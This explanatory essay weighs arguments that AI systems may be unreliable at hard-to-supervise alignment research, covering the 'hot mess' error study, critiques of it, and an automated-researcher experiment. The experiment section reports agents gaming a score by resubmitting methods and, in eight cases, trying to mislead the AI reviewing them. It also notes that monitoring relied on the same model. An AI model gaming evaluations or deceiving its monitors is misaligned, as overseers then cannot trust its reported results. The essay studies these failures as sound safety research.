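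Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, so the results are for systems that are now old. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. The researchers used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions and software tests.

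Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This may be partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But Hägele and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and those attempts were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

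Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Unlike Wentworth's story, this one involves no hostile AI at any stage. The harm would be limited, as in other industrial accidents, unless many important systems depended on the same AI and failed together.

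Averaging several answers reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the example where the right answer is 100, averages of 25 attempts would have a variance of 5, but the squared bias would still be 25. Averaging also helps little if an AI's first action cannot be undone.

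Most of the historical errors were systematic, so repeating the work would not have exposed them. The Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software would have used the wrong unit every time, and the Therac-25's faults would have recurred whenever an operator repeated the same keystrokes with the same timing. The replication crisis is a partial exception, because new data exposed many chance findings.

If the industrial-accident forecast is right, many AI errors should be easier to catch than the historical ones, since a developer could run a task twice and look for differences. That would weaken the premise that AI errors will be harder to spot. But Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only because they knew the right answers or had clear targets, which hard-to-supervise tasks lack.

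They also warn that systematic error could dominate if developers train capable AI systems towards a badly chosen goal. Human approval is such a goal on tasks where people often approve of wrong answers, so this warning supports Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training.

Critics disputed the forecast soon after the paper came out. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that in most of the experiments, errors became more consistent or stayed equally consistent as models got larger. It also points out that variance's share of the error is a poor measure of danger, because an almost perfect model could still count as highly incoherent if its few errors were inconsistent.

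One of the paper's researchers replied that some of the writing overstated the results' implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised a revision. The revised summary calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that even without these problems, the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. The finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors seems fairly solid for the models tested, but it is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would fail.

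### Can developers learn from failures in time?

The most direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to dispute their fifth premise, that trial and error will not correct a wrong assessment in time. When a bridge falls, engineers find out why and build the next one differently. AI developers have also seen chatbots behave badly in public and changed how they train them. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be small enough to survive, and the previous system can help people supervise it.

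Experience so far somewhat supports this reply. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says most current language models are pretty well aligned, though with some issues.

But visible failures do not always lead to quick corrections. Investigators were already looking for the cause when MCAS caused a second crash and when the Therac-25 injured more patients. People had time to learn in both cases because each failure harmed a limited number of people and the next one could be prevented.

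The bridge comparison also assumes that early failures reveal the mistakes that matter later. A safety method might work on today's models only because they aren't capable enough to get around it. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can currently test methods reliably only on systems weaker than people, and that these systems often reveal themselves by stating their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive. A more capable system might not reveal itself in either way.

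The disagreement therefore depends on whether a survivable failure exposes the mistake before there is a system whose failure people could not survive. Smooth progress in average ability makes an early warning of this kind more likely but does not guarantee it, because even a small increase in ability could let a system get around a particular safeguard.

A commenter on Demski's post doubted Wentworth's story for a different reason. The commenter argued that if an AI produces plausible nonsense about safety, its ideas for improving AI should be nonsense too, so it could not help build a dangerous successor. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether an idea immediately improves a system and discard it if it doesn't, but that long-term effects take much longer to appear, so developers keep ideas that seem to work but cause trouble later.

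Demski's reply explains how an AI could be useful for building its successor but unreliable about the successor's safety. It fits the distinction between tasks with quick, clear feedback and tasks that are hard to supervise. The explanation would not apply if making AI much more capable also required judgements that took years to test.

The same commenter disputed the assumption that safety assessments will guide developers' decisions, which is Bowkis and colleagues' first premise. An AI might honestly answer that it does not know how to make a superintelligence safe, and people might build one anyway. The catastrophe would then come from ignoring a warning, and better checking of AI research would not prevent it. Demski agreed that his argument partly depends on developers caring whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed.

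### What automated researchers have done

Others dispute the second premise, that alignment research depends on tasks people cannot supervise well. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He also thinks some kinds of alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate. The replication crisis makes the record of normal science look less reassuring, although the scientists who exposed the crisis also used normal scientific methods.

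Stronger evidence came in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten known problems in language models, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

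1. An agent read earlier research and proposed a training method.
2. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions for training.
3. The agent trained a small language model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly declined.
5. The agents shared the result and tried again.

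Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the training had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 27%.

The agents succeeded on all ten problems. The top-scoring methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every case.

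Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised its score.

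Another experiment was closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a test covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training.

These results show that AI can already do a useful part of alignment research without relying on people's opinions of the work. They count against any claim that all alignment research is hard to supervise. But the argument made by Bowkis and colleagues requires only that some of the important judgements are hard. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with existing tests, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues and say that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

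The experiment even somewhat supports the worry about indirect evidence. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues could see this because they had other tests of the same problem. If nobody had noticed the problem yet, there would be no other benchmark to show whether the first was misleading.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a higher score, much as a researcher might repeat an analysis until the result was significant. In eight, they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals, which was clearly not an honest error. None of the methods in Chen and colleagues' final results came from a cheating attempt. But the 2.4% includes only the attempts their monitoring caught, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model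 that did the research, made the final decision on each suspected case.

### Training AI for tasks people cannot judge

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need AI systems that do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They discuss two ways to train such systems and think neither is ready.

Developers could train an AI on similar tasks with known answers and hope that its skill carries over. For example, an AI that learned to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But it might only learn what the existing tests measure. If people cannot judge the new tests, they cannot tell whether the training worked.

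The alternative is scalable oversight, which often means dividing a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim and a person judges a single disputed step. Experts may still disagree on some of the smaller questions because they require judgement. Someone also has to combine the answers, and current methods do not properly account for answers that depend on the same assumption, as in the example of the ten studies.

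Researchers could test parts of the argument now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI systems research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended, so that the right answers are known. They also propose an experiment in which one AI hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Like the inspection studies that planted errors in spreadsheets, this would show how many errors reviewers miss, and which kinds. But the planted errors would have to resemble the ones AI systems make by accident, which may be difficult if nobody has noticed those yet.
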